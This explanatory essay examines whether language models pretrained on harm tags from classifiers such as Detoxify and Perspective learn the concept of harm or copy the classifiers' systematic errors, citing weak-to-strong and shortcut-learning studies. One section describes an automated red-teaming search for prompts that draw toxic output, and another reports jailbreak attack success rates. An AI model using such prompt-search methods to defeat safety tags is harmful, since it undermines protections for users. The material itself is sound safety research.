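Korbak and colleagues ran Detoxify on single sentences from a much wider range of text than reader comments. Cues that worked in comment threads may fail on this text. For instance, Dixon and colleagues found that toxic Wikipedia comments tended to be short, and a classifier that had learned this would give higher toxicity scores to short sentences in any kind of text.

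The experiment used a very strict threshold of 0.00056. If an identity term raised a harmless sentence's score from 0.0003 to 0.003, the sentence would get the bad tag, even though it would easily pass with a cut-off of 0.5. The strict threshold would also catch some polite insults that Detoxify scores only slightly above its minimum. The experiment's tags therefore probably contained more false alarms, and fewer misses, than tests at ordinary thresholds would suggest.

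### The two scorers of *Safety Pretraining*

Maini and colleagues built their scorer for web text. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, graded a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 to provide reference scores. The team then compared several cheaper models on 128 random web pages to see which could approximate those scores.

The Llama models scored pages far too severely, often giving 4 or 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers had scored 0. The smaller Llama model gave a 3 to a report on rainfall forecasts for a Canadian valley, citing "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity". Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small model from another family, gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens, citing illegal activity.

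A language model could learn different things from these errors. The sunglasses article mentions radiation and a fiery end of the world, so the scorer may have a quirk of reacting to alarming words. Nothing on the Christmas page explains its score, so that error may be random.

The final system combined two scorers. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model given the same grading instructions as GPT-4o-mini. The other was a small classifier built on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a passage's content. It was trained on 3,000 examples each from the forum 4chan, *ToxiGen* and Jigsaw's toxic comments, and 30,000 mostly safe web pages. The harmful examples were therefore largely forum posts, comments and single sentences, while the safe ones were largely web pages. The classifier could learn to treat a chatty style as a sign of harm, by the same mechanism that gave "gay"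 its high score.

Maini and colleagues kept the higher of the two scores. In the table, a score of 1 or more counts as unsafe. The table is based on their published results for 3,001 held-out texts, of which GPT-4o-mini had graded 2,548 as safe and 453 as unsafe.

| Scorer | False alarms | Misses | Share of flags that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding classifier | 191 (7.5%) | 102 (22.5%) | 35% |
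| Qwen 2.5-7B | 621 (24.4%) | 48 (10.6%) | 61% |
| Higher of the two scores | 671 (26.3%) | 22 (4.9%) | 61% |

Under this rule, a harmful text gets through only when both scorers miss it, but a harmless text gets flagged when either scorer raises a false alarm. Taking the maximum therefore never produces more misses than either scorer alone, or fewer false alarms. Maini and colleagues accepted this because they mainly wanted to keep harmful text out of the data they treated as safe. Only 1.2% of the texts that passed were unsafe, compared with 4.1% for the embedding classifier alone. If developers add the warning token to everything scoring above 0, however, most of the texts they tag will be harmless.

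A second scorer helps most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. The counts imply that 141 of the embedding classifier's 191 false alarms were also false alarms for Qwen. If their errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about 47. Both also missed the same 22 unsafe texts, about twice as many as expected by chance.

These figures leave out the errors that both scorers share with GPT-4o-mini, because the table treats GPT-4o-mini's grades as correct. If all three models rate a polite insult as safe, the table counts it as a safe text that the system handled correctly.

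## What do networks learn from labels that are wrong in a regular way?

Harm classifiers err in regular ways, but a language model trained on their tags doesn't necessarily learn those errors. Whether it does depends on which rule a network learns when several fit its labels, and on how it handles labels that contradict the simplest rule. Most of the evidence comes from image recognition, small grammar tasks and experiments in which a weak model labels data for a strong one, rather than from tagging itself.

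### Labels that fit more than one rule

At least three rules sorted the training pictures of stars and moons correctly: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues point out that no test on similar pictures can show which of these a network has learned. Ordinary photographs have the same ambiguity. Cows usually stand on grass, and a network that recognises them there may miss a cow on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify each scan's hospital, for instance from a metal token in the image, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

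A network's design can rule out a shortcut. The network that sorted stars from moons by location had separate connections for every pixel. A convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have used location. A network's tendency to learn some rules over others is called its *inductive bias*. More data of the same kind doesn't remove the shortcut, because even very large datasets contain the same regularities.

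Language models get much of their inductive bias from pretraining. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how this bias changes with the amount of pretraining text. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Three versions trained on 1 million words, three on 10 million, three on 100 million and three on 1 billion. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which had trained on about 30 billion.

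They then trained each model to sort sentences into two classes, using labels that fitted two rules equally well. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" (the linguistic rule) and "the" somewhere before "a" (the surface rule), while no sentence in the second class had either. In the test sentences, the two rules pointed to different classes. A score of 1 meant that the model always followed the linguistic rule, and −1 that it always followed the surface rule. Pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features gave 20 tasks.

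A model can only follow a rule if it represents the relevant feature, so the researchers first used unambiguous labels to test whether the models represented each one. Nearly all the models passed; some with little pretraining failed on two of the linguistic features. Yet in the ambiguous tasks, every model except RoBERTa-base mostly followed the surface rule. RoBERTa-base leaned towards the linguistic rule but still often followed the surface one.

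One surface feature was whether the sentence contained "the", the same kind of cue as "contains *kill*". RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually ignored this feature, even when it matched the labels perfectly. The models rarely relied on sentence length but relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case.

These results give reason to hope that a tag will attach to the concept of harm, since current language models train on far more text than RoBERTa-base did. But they also show a long delay between representing a feature and using it. For much of its training, a model could represent contempt while its tag still depended on rude words. Harm is also a harder concept than a verb ending, and Warstadt and colleagues expect features that require knowledge of the world to need more pretraining before a model relies on them.

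### A small share of decisive examples

In real data, some examples usually fit one rule and contradict the other. Warstadt and colleagues imitated this by replacing up to 1% of the training sentences with ones that fitted only the linguistic rule. The table shows what share was needed before the models began to favor that rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share at which the linguistic rule overtook the surface rule |
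|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already under way with none |

In a task that paired irregular verbs with title case, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 such sentences out of 10,000.

A tagged corpus also contains decisive examples, the disagreement set, but they favour the classifier's rule over the concept of harm. In the invented corpus they made up 1.5% of all segments, a larger share than any in Warstadt and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments didn't cover the reverse case, in which a model that leans towards the deeper rule is trained on a few examples that support only the surface one. But if 0.3% of the data can overturn one preference, 1.5% of contrary tags may overturn a preference for the concept of harm. The disagreement set is spread over many quirks, though,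 so each has much less than 1.5% to support it, and this might protect the preference.

### Random errors and regular errors

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 harmless recipe sentences with the word "kill". If the classifier mislabeled one text in ten at random, about 100 of them would be tagged bad and 900 good. A model trained on them would learn to rate such sentences as probably good, and more data would reinforce that rating. If the classifier instead flagged every sentence with "kill", all 1,000 would be tagged bad, and more data would reinforce the wrong rating.

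Random errors therefore average out in the model's verdict, but they still affect its output. If a scorer's only fault were flipping 5% of its verdicts at random, 1,000 of the 20,000 harmful segments in the invented corpus would be tagged good. An ideal learner would then write harmful text about 0.1% of the time after the good tag. That text would have the same mix of overt and veiled harm as the corpus, instead of being mostly veiled.

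An appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compares the two kinds of error directly. The researchers trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal activations for a set of science questions. The "supervisors" used only part of the activations. The "students" learned from the supervisors' labels and could use that part and more, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly. The students did little better than their supervisors and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied errors.

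The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct ones and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisors' labels had been. This time the students became substantially more accurate than the labels they had learned from. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to one supervisor's labels. A student that used all the activations roughly matched that supervisor's accuracy before the flips, having removed the random errors but kept the regular ones.

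### A weak supervisor and a strong student

The main experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used the errors that small language models make naturally. The researchers trained a small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure, *performance gap recovered*, is the part of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

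gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In a small experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled pictures with 56.6% accuracy. A student network that copied it exactly would score the same. A student built on a network that had learned from unlabelled images reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. AlexNet's labels were therefore enough for it to recover 7.6 of the 18.3 points between 56.6% and 74.9%, or 41.5% of the gap.

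Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language tasks, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors and over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. When predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, they usually recovered about 10%, and almost never more than 20%.

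The researchers say the gains occur because a strong pretrained model already represents the task, so the labels only have to identify it. Dearnaley hopes tags will work the same way. But the results were weakest for judging chatbot replies, arguably the task closest to judging harm.

### Which errors the student copies

Comparing the student's rate of agreement with its supervisor to the supervisor's accuracy gives a rough measure of copying. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, both must make the same error on at least 10% of the examples. In the ordinary version of the experiment, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

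Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of other, smaller models, at least when training data are limited. They also cite earlier work that found it surprisingly hard to make one network match another's predictions exactly, even with ample capacity.

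The students copied more of the supervisor's errors as training went on. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks. A developer can't use this method, because finding the peak requires correct labels.

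The researchers had more success with a *confidence loss*, an extra term in the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It especially reduced the student's copying of the supervisor's errors. When student and supervisor were close in size, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Conditional training has no such term, so it doesn't reward a language model for distinguishing wrong tags from right ones.

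The kind of error mattered as well as the number. In another set of experiments, the researchers began with correct labels and flipped enough to match a weak model's error rate. When they flipped the labels on the longest questions, the students learned the false labels much faster than they learned a weak model's natural errors. When they flipped labels at random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

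The most extreme test added the supervisor's label to the question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the model could copy the label without understanding the task. The average gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

A model that copies its supervisor's errors can still have the correct answer in its activations. On some of the language tasks, a linear probe trained with correct labels on the original model's activations was right 72% of the time. After the model had trained on the weak labels, the same kind of probe was right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for the model trained on correct labels throughout. Training on faulty labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the activations, even though the model's output still repeated some of its supervisor's mistakes.

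### When copying an error costs something

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a condition under which a student corrects its teacher, namely that the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere.

A student whose verdict depends only on meaning would be less likely to copy the scorer's false alarms. For example, the scorer might flag the recipe step "Kill the heat before it browns" but pass "Turn off the heat before it browns". This student has to treat the two sentences alike, so if it copies the false alarm, it gets the tags wrong for the second sentence and all the other harmless paraphrases that the scorer passed. It makes fewer errors if it calls them all good. But a student that can use the word "kill" can tell the two sentences apart, so it can copy the false alarm without getting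 the other tags wrong.

The study's experiment has the same structure. The teacher labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. A student that represents a review as a bag of words can copy this rule perfectly by giving weight to only those two words. Lang and colleagues instead used a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. That student could not fit the teacher's labels exactly.

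Their theorem limits the student's error. If the student gives the same answer to a review and to all its paraphrases, then

student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + α × (1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the teacher's error rate on reviews of one class, and c measures how closely the wrongly labelled reviews are connected to correctly labelled ones. If a set contains a sizeable share of the correctly labelled reviews, its paraphrases must include at least c times that share of the wrongly labelled ones. A large c limits how differently the student can treat the two groups.

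For negative reviews, the teacher, a crude rule, was wrong 11% of the time, the student disagreed with it on 12%, and the estimate of c was 0.848. The formula limits the student's error to about 9%, and a sharper version limits it to 5%. The student's actual error was 4%, so it had corrected most of its teacher's mistakes. For positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and c was only 0.497. The limit was 37%, higher than the teacher's own error, and the student kept the teacher's mistakes, with an error of 35%.

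Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a related result for students that predict a number. They measure error as average squared difference and call the student's remaining error on the teacher's labels its *misfit*. Under their assumptions, the student's true error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit. If the teacher's true error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's true error is at most 0.06.

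The theorem assumes that the student can represent the correct answer and that the functions it can learn form a convex set, meaning that the set includes every weighted average of any two of its members. The set is convex when training adjusts only a network's last layer. If the student can represent both the teacher's rule and the correct one, the teacher's rule fits the tags best, so the misfit and the gain are both zero.

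Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that three mechanisms can produce the gain in simple models. The first two involve regularisation, a penalty that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. First, a student can smooth away errors that its teacher made by fitting noise, unless the teacher was already smooth enough. Second, the student's penalty may suit the task better, perhaps because of better pretraining, in which case the student can beat even a well-tuned teacher. Third, the student can learn the easy, task-specific part from the teacher and keep the difficult part from its own pretraining.

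Smoothing would help with errors that a scorer picked up by chance from a small training set. It would do little about the false alarms on "gay", because that word was correlated with toxicity in the Wikipedia comments. Only the third mechanism could give a language model a better idea of harm than its scorer has. The model would learn from the tag that some texts are unwelcome, which is the easy part, and fill in the rest of the concept from what it knows about how people react to insults.

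### Cheap and expensive quirks in a tagged corpus

These results suggest that a language model most easily copies quirks that depend on something it already represents, such as a word, a dialect or a chatty style. In the science-question experiment, too, the supervisors used only features that the students also had.

Errors with no visible cause, such as the unsafe score for the Christmas worksheets, are harder to learn, and a language model would probably treat most such tags as noise. If it did, it would judge these texts more accurately than the scorer does, though it might do no better on texts containing the word "kill".

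A model can reproduce the classifier's misses without learning anything about them. If it ties the bad tag only to rude words, it will treat polite contempt as good, just as the classifier does. A model that ties the tag to the concept of harm would have to learn an exception to do the same, because it would otherwise treat contempt without rude words as bad. How easily a model learns to reproduce misses therefore depends on what it ties the tag to first.

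A developer could look for simple quirks before training. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model is given batches of training texts without their labels and prompted to list surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. It returns each pattern with code that tests whether a text has it. With harm tags, the developer could run the code over the corpus to see which patterns correlate with the scorer's false alarms, then test the language model trained on the tags for those same patterns.

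The source of the scorer's training data may matter too. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies teachers that rely on a misleading cue, such as grass in pictures of cows. Examples where the cue misleads, such as cows on sand, are called the minority group. In the paper's mathematical model, a student with enough labels always improves on its teacher if the minority group's share is the same in the teacher's and student's training data. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the difference grows. The paper's experiments with several image datasets agree with this.

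Tagging usually involves such a difference. Harmless mentions of gay people, for example, probably make up a different share of the text that Detoxify tagged than of the comments it learned from. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, which consistently improved results across ten teacher-student pairs. The method doesn't require knowing in advance which cue is misleading, so it might also work for tags, but they tested it on classification, not text generation.

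### Predicting the text from its label

Most of these experiments train a model to predict a label from an example. When a tag comes before a sentence, the model instead learns to predict the sentence from the tag. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether the direction of prediction affects the use of shortcuts. For their text experiment, they trained a language model from scratch on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and put a token for the label in front of each comment. They then used Bayes' rule to turn the model into a classifier, as *GeDi* does.

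They measured accuracy on all comments and on the worst group, where each group combines a label with an identity mentioned in the comment. An ordinary classifier, also trained from scratch, was right on 90.6% of all comments but only 53.3% of the worst group. The language model was right on 79.8% and 61.4%, so it gained about 8 points on the worst group but lost almost 11 overall. A standard classifier trained with a correction for unequal class sizes reached 90.1% and 58.1%, which is most of the worst-group improvement with little loss of overall accuracy and without the reversal. The method did much better on several image datasets, where it often improved both figures.

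According to Li and colleagues, the effect arises because an ordinary classifier can stop learning from most examples once one strong cue separates the classes, while a model that predicts the whole text has to learn all the text's features. That model can then give the most weight to the features that correlate most consistently with the label.

People labeled CivilComments, so the features that match its labels most consistently should be those of toxicity. In a corpus tagged by a scorer, the most consistent features are the ones the scorer uses. The same mechanism would then lead the model to learn the scorer's rule more faithfully, including its quirks. It would protect the model only from cues that happen to accompany the scorer's tags.

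Maini and colleagues' model predicts warning tokens from text, as an ordinary classifier predicts labels, so by this reasoning a single strong cue could more easily dominate. But the model also predicts the rest of the text, so it has other features available that a classifier trained only on labels might never learn.

### Where pretraining differs

The student models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* had finished pretraining before they received any faulty labels, whereas a model trained on tagged text from the beginning starts with random weights. Early in training, it resembles the RoBERTa models that had read only a million words and strongly favoured surface rules, so it will probably associate the tag with individual words first. As it learns to represent politeness and contempt, it could come to associate the tag with deeper features like these. But training favours that change only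 where individual words predict the tags badly. Where the classifier itself relies on particular words, training continues to reinforce the model's association between those words and the tag.

The science-question students also learned from only 13,000 labelled examples, whereas Korbak and colleagues tagged roughly ten thousand times as many sentences. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* acknowledges that with infinite data, a student trained in the ordinary way should imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. Its students began to fit their supervisors' errors within one pass through a limited dataset. Conditional training gives a model far more opportunity to fit its classifier's errors, although the tag's small contribution to the loss may slow this.

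In the original experiments, the researchers worried that their students had an unfair advantage, because the pretraining text probably contained human answers to many of the tasks. This matters less here because a language model trained on a tagged corpus really does have that advantage. It trains on people's objections to polite insults whatever tags the scorer gives them.

### Noisy labels when filtering single tokens

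Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested faulty labels in pretraining from scratch. They wanted to keep models from learning medicine, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. A classifier marked individual tokens as medical. Training then ignored the model's predictions of those tokens, and in some versions also hid the tokens from the model. The marks were used only for filtering, so the model never received a tag to learn from, but the experiments show how much a labeller's errors can matter during pretraining.

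The researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping 5% of its labels would raise that error rate to about 15%. Filtering became much less effective as errors increased, and the first few added errors reduced its effectiveness the most.

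This is consistent with the finding that random errors average out. A filter is meant to keep text away from the model, and the model can learn some medicine from every medical token the filter misses, whether or not the misses follow a pattern. In a tagged corpus, a random miss likewise puts harmful text after the good tag, but it doesn't teach the model a false rule about what harm is.

A stricter threshold could compensate for a poor classifier. When Rathi and Radford removed a larger share of tokens, larger models came closer to the goal of poor medical knowledge and good general knowledge. The stricter filters also made the models somewhat worse at everything. With tagging, the drawback would be that the good tag covers a narrower range of harmless writing.

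Rathi and Radford also tested how regular errors affect the classifiers themselves. They trained a weak classifier on top of a language model with 13 million parameters, had it label new data, and used those labels to train a second classifier on top of a model with 224 million parameters. The second classifier was better than the first at judging single tokens but consistently worse at judging whole documents.

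Labels that were too coarse caused less trouble. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whole documents or sentences, then gave every token the label of its document or sentence, so even "the" was labeled medical when it appeared in a medical article. A token classifier trained on these labels was only slightly worse than one trained on detailed labels. This is probably because "the" also appears in many non-medical texts, so its false labels largely cancel out, whereas "catheter" appears mostly in medical texts and keeps its medical label.

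If a scorer flags "kill" in every context, its errors don't cancel out in this way. Maini and colleagues also scored whole passages, so the document-level failure is the closer comparison for their tags. The comparison is imperfect because the strong classifiers were linear probes on a fixed model, and because a subject such as medicine is easier to recognise by its vocabulary than harm is.

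## What have experiments with tagged pretraining measured?

A drop in harmful output is only as informative as the method used to judge the outputs. Korbak and colleagues used the classifier that had supplied their tags, and Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) did the same with theirs in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. Maini and colleagues used a different model as the judge. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tagged documents with their web addresses instead in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their work is a useful comparison because no harm classifier chose the tags.

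| Experiment | Parameters | Source of the tags | Judge of harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | 124 million | Detoxify | Detoxify |
| Prabhumoye and colleagues | 357 million and 1.3 billion | Perspective | Perspective |
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Qwen 2.5-7B and an embedding classifier | HarmBench classifier |
| Gao and colleagues | 600 million to 8 billion | Web addresses | Detoxify |

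### Detoxify as tagger and judge

Korbak and colleagues trained a model the size of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and other documents. They scored every sentence for toxicity with the version of Detoxify trained on Jigsaw's data about unintended bias. That version may therefore raise fewer false alarms on identity terms than the early classifiers Dixon and colleagues studied.

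After training, the team generated 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens, starting each from the good tag alone, and averaged the toxicity probabilities that Detoxify gave them. The average was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without tags.

The tagged model kept its general ability. It was slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting the last word of a passage, though its word choice was somewhat less varied. These measurements are independent of Detoxify but don't concern harm.

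The team also used Detoxify to help choose the threshold for the good tag. They tried several and picked one based on the output's Detoxify score and how closely the model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Detoxify therefore supplied the tags, influenced the threshold and graded the result, and no human judgement corrected it at any of these stages.

The toxicity score was still falling when training ended, which Korbak and colleagues take as a sign that more training text would lower it further. They are probably right, but the score would keep falling whether the model was getting better at recognising harm or copying more of the classifier's errors, as the student models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* did with their supervisors' errors.

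### Searching for prompts that defeat the tag

The same team also tried red-teaming, searching for prompts that make a model produce unwanted output. They started with sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection, choosing ones known to draw toxic continuations. The model wrote 512 responses to each prompt, always with the good tag in front, and the prompt's score was Detoxify's average toxicity score for those responses. A program then picked four prompts, favouring those with high scores, and gave them as examples to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, which wrote 20 more. Each run of this procedure lasted ten rounds, and the team did ten runs.

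Even after ten rounds, the tagged model's responses were up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary model's, but they kept getting more toxic from round toround, with no clear plateau. One likely reason is that the training text has an abusive opening right after a good tag only where Detoxify missed the abuse. This is rare, so the model gets little evidence about what should follow.

The search could find only the failures that Detoxify detects. A prompt with an average score of 0.3 was about seven times as likely to be picked as one with 0.1. If a prompt led the model to write polite contempt that Detoxify scored at 0.02, the search would effectively drop it. If another prompt led to harmless sentences that Detoxify scored at 0.4, the search would treat it as a successful attack and use it as an example for generating new ones.

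Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of flagged text, was the most robust method in this test. The resulting model had excellent Detoxify scores, and the damage from training showed up only in an unrelated test, where the model did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage.

### Private details and tidy code

Korbak and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other properties. In one, the model was supposed to avoid revealing personal information. The scorer, a program called Scrubadub, combined fixed patterns for items such as email addresses and card numbers with software that recognises the names of people, places and organisations. A scorer of this kind would count both names in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" as personal information, although the sentence reveals nothing private. A model could therefore improve its score by not mentioning historical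 figures, which wouldn't protect anyone's privacy.

The other property was compliance with PEP8, the Python style guide. The scorer, pycodestyle, checks code against rules taken from the guide, so it reports very nearly what the guide forbids, and grading the output with the same checker is reasonable. The team used the same training method and the same kind of evaluation for toxicity, but that result depends on how well Detoxify detects toxicity.

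The model trained with style tags did worse than the ordinary model on HumanEval, a test that runs generated programs to see whether they work. The PEP8 score would not have shown this, because even an accurate style checker measures only style.

### Tags written as sentences

Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA trained larger models on up to 150 million text samples, mostly from the web and each 2,000 tokens long. Perspective scored the samples. One version of the experiment used numeric tags, such as "toxicity: 0.1", and the other used English phrases, such as "This is a non-toxic post."

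They tagged only samples with very high or very low scores. In the version with English tags, they gave a toxic tag to 90% of the samples that scored 0.5 or more and a non-toxic tag to 90% of those below 0.1, which left about 65% of all samples untagged. This keeps Perspective's borderline scores out of the tags, but not its confident mistakes. A polite insult that scored 0.02, for example, would still usually be tagged non-toxic. Tagging part of the corpus seems to be enough to steer a model. Korbak and colleagues note that Google got good results for toxicity in PaLM 2 by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining text.

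The models continued about 100,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts 25 times each, with at most 20 tokens per continuation. The main measure was how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic according to Perspective. With the English non-toxic tag in front, this happened 61% less often than with an ordinary model, and the lowest rate was 0.14. Filtering out the samples that scored 0.5 or more and replacing them with non-toxic ones reduced the rate by only 17%. Most of the benefit depended on using the tag at generation time, which made the reduction 54 percentage points larger than leaving it out.

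An English tag might be easier for the model to connect to the concept of harm than a special token, because the model also reads "toxic" and "respectable" in ordinary sentences with their usual meanings. The English tags worked better overall than the numerical ones, but non-toxic tags also appeared on 31% of all samples in the English version, compared with 17% in the numerical version. Because the wording and the amount of tagging both changed, the comparison can't show which one helped.

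The tags may also have reflected only the start of each sample. If Perspective's 501-character limit already applied when Prabhumoye and colleagues tagged their corpus, each tag described roughly the first 100 of a sample's 2,000 tokens. A sample that began politely and turned abusive later would have counted as non-toxic. The test would probably not have detected this, because its short continuations come soon after the tag.

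Prabhumoye and colleagues justify relying on Perspective alone by citing Wang and others (2022), who had found a correlation of 0.97 between Perspective's scores and human ratings. That is good evidence about the texts in the earlier study, but those texts didn't come from models trained on Perspective's tags. As in the invented corpus, the toxic text that remains after such training is likely to be mostly text that Perspective misses. The correlation could therefore be much lower for these models' output, and people would have to rate that output to find out.

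### Recognising offensive text without the tag

Prabhumoye and colleagues also tested whether their models could recognise offensive text. The four tasks were to decide whether a text was offensive, whether it was an intentional insult, whether it contained lewd language, and whether it targeted a group or an individual. They gave each model 32 labelled examples in its prompt and had it classify new texts. The version with English tags had an average AUC 1.3% higher than the ordinary model's.

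This result is much smaller than the 61% reduction, but it is better evidence of concept learning. The labels came from a separate dataset, so the correct answers didn't depend on Perspective. The researchers also left the tags out of the prompts. The result therefore reflects what the model had learned about offensive text, not just how its writing changes after a particular phrase.

The gain is very small, though. If the ordinary model ranked the offensive text above the inoffensive one in 60% of pairs (an AUC of 0.60), a 1.3% improvement would raise its AUC to about 0.608, or eight more correct rankings per thousand pairs. The researchers ran the tasks mainly to check that their method didn't damage a model's ability to detect bias, as filtering can, and the result supports that more modest conclusion well.

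A model could also have made this gain by imitating Perspective. Perspective is right about many offensive texts, so copying its rules would help on any reasonable test of offensiveness. Calculating the AUC only on texts that Perspective gets wrong at some fixed threshold would be more revealing. Perspective scores every inoffensive text in that set above the threshold and every offensive one below it. A perfect copy of Perspective would therefore rank every inoffensive text as more offensive than every offensive one and get an AUC of 0, while a model with a good grasp of the concept would score well above 0.5.

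### Warnings and SafeBeam

*Safety Pretraining* used tags alongside other methods. Maini and colleagues used an educational style to rewrite passages that had scored 1 to 3. They turned passages that had scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those conversations into moral lessons. All the models later went through instruction training, which taught them to answer requests and refuse harmful ones.

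The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Further training of this kind can weaken a model's refusals, even though the problems have nothing to do with safety. The table shows the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complied with, as Maini and colleagues measured it at each stage.

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
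|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After mathematics training | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The rewritten data account for much of the improvement. Training only on passages with a score of 0 worsened the final rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding the rewritten passages lowered it to 33.6%, adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the moral lessons lowered it to 23.0%.

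SafeBeam is a search procedure that discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to draw a warning. It compares the candidates only with each other, so with 40 candidates it discards 20 and keeps 20 no matter how many are harmful.

*Safety Pretraining* doesn't state clearly whether the 23.0% model had the warning tokens in its training text. If it did, SafeBeam alone accounts for the further drop to 8.3%. Otherwise, the tags may have changed the model's behaviour before SafeBeam used them.

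Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tags only during instruction training, after standard pretraining. The attack success rate was then about 30%, compared with about 8% when the tags were there from the start. They conclude that tagging has to begin in pretraining. However, the 8% matches the rate for the full system, whose training data also included rewritten passages, refusals and moral lessons. If the two models also differed in those data, the comparison exaggerates how much the timing of the tags matters.

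During instruction training, the tagged models also saw tagged examples from WildGuardMix, a separate safety dataset. Any concept of harm that the models tied to the tag could therefore come partly from those examples, not only from the two scorers used in pretraining.

### Who judged the attacks?

A classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of tests for harmful behaviour, labelled each attack a success or a failure. It is a different model from the scorers that produced the tags. The scorers graded how unsafe a passage was, whereas the HarmBench classifier takes a description of a harmful behaviour and checks whether the text carries it out. Its instructions exclude text that merely discusses the behaviour, so alarming words alone shouldn't count as a success.

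A model that had learned only to avoid the scorers' trigger words might not do well with this judge. The fall to 8.3% is therefore better evidence of concept learning than a low Detoxify score in a model trained on Detoxify's tags. But most of the attacks are probably outside the disagreement set. The examples of harmful completions in *Safety Pretraining* include a campaign to ridicule overweight people and a poem praising the Nazis. A reasonable scorer and a careful reader would both rate these as harmful, so a model could learn to avoid them from either one's ratings.

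Under the judge's rules, vague or very short answers don't count as successful attacks. SafeBeam repeatedly discards the candidates most likely to draw a warning, so it could also lower the attack success rate by making a model's answers to harmful requests vaguer, even though the model would still be answering them. Someone would have to read the answers to see how often this happens.

Maini and colleagues also tested for false alarms with 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. The judge's instructions give the example "killing time at the airport", which, like "kill the heat", uses a violent word harmlessly. The judge for this test was GPT-4o-mini, which had also supplied the reference grades for choosing and testing the scorers. If GPT-4o-mini is wrong about what counts as harmless, that error could have affected both the tags and this evaluation.

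In ratings by GPT-4o-mini, the safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the standard one. But the published comparison doesn't include SafeBeam, the step that acts directly on the tag. If the model had learned to predict a warning after "killing", SafeBeam is where that quirk would most likely affect a user with a harmless question.

### A tag with no harm classifier behind it

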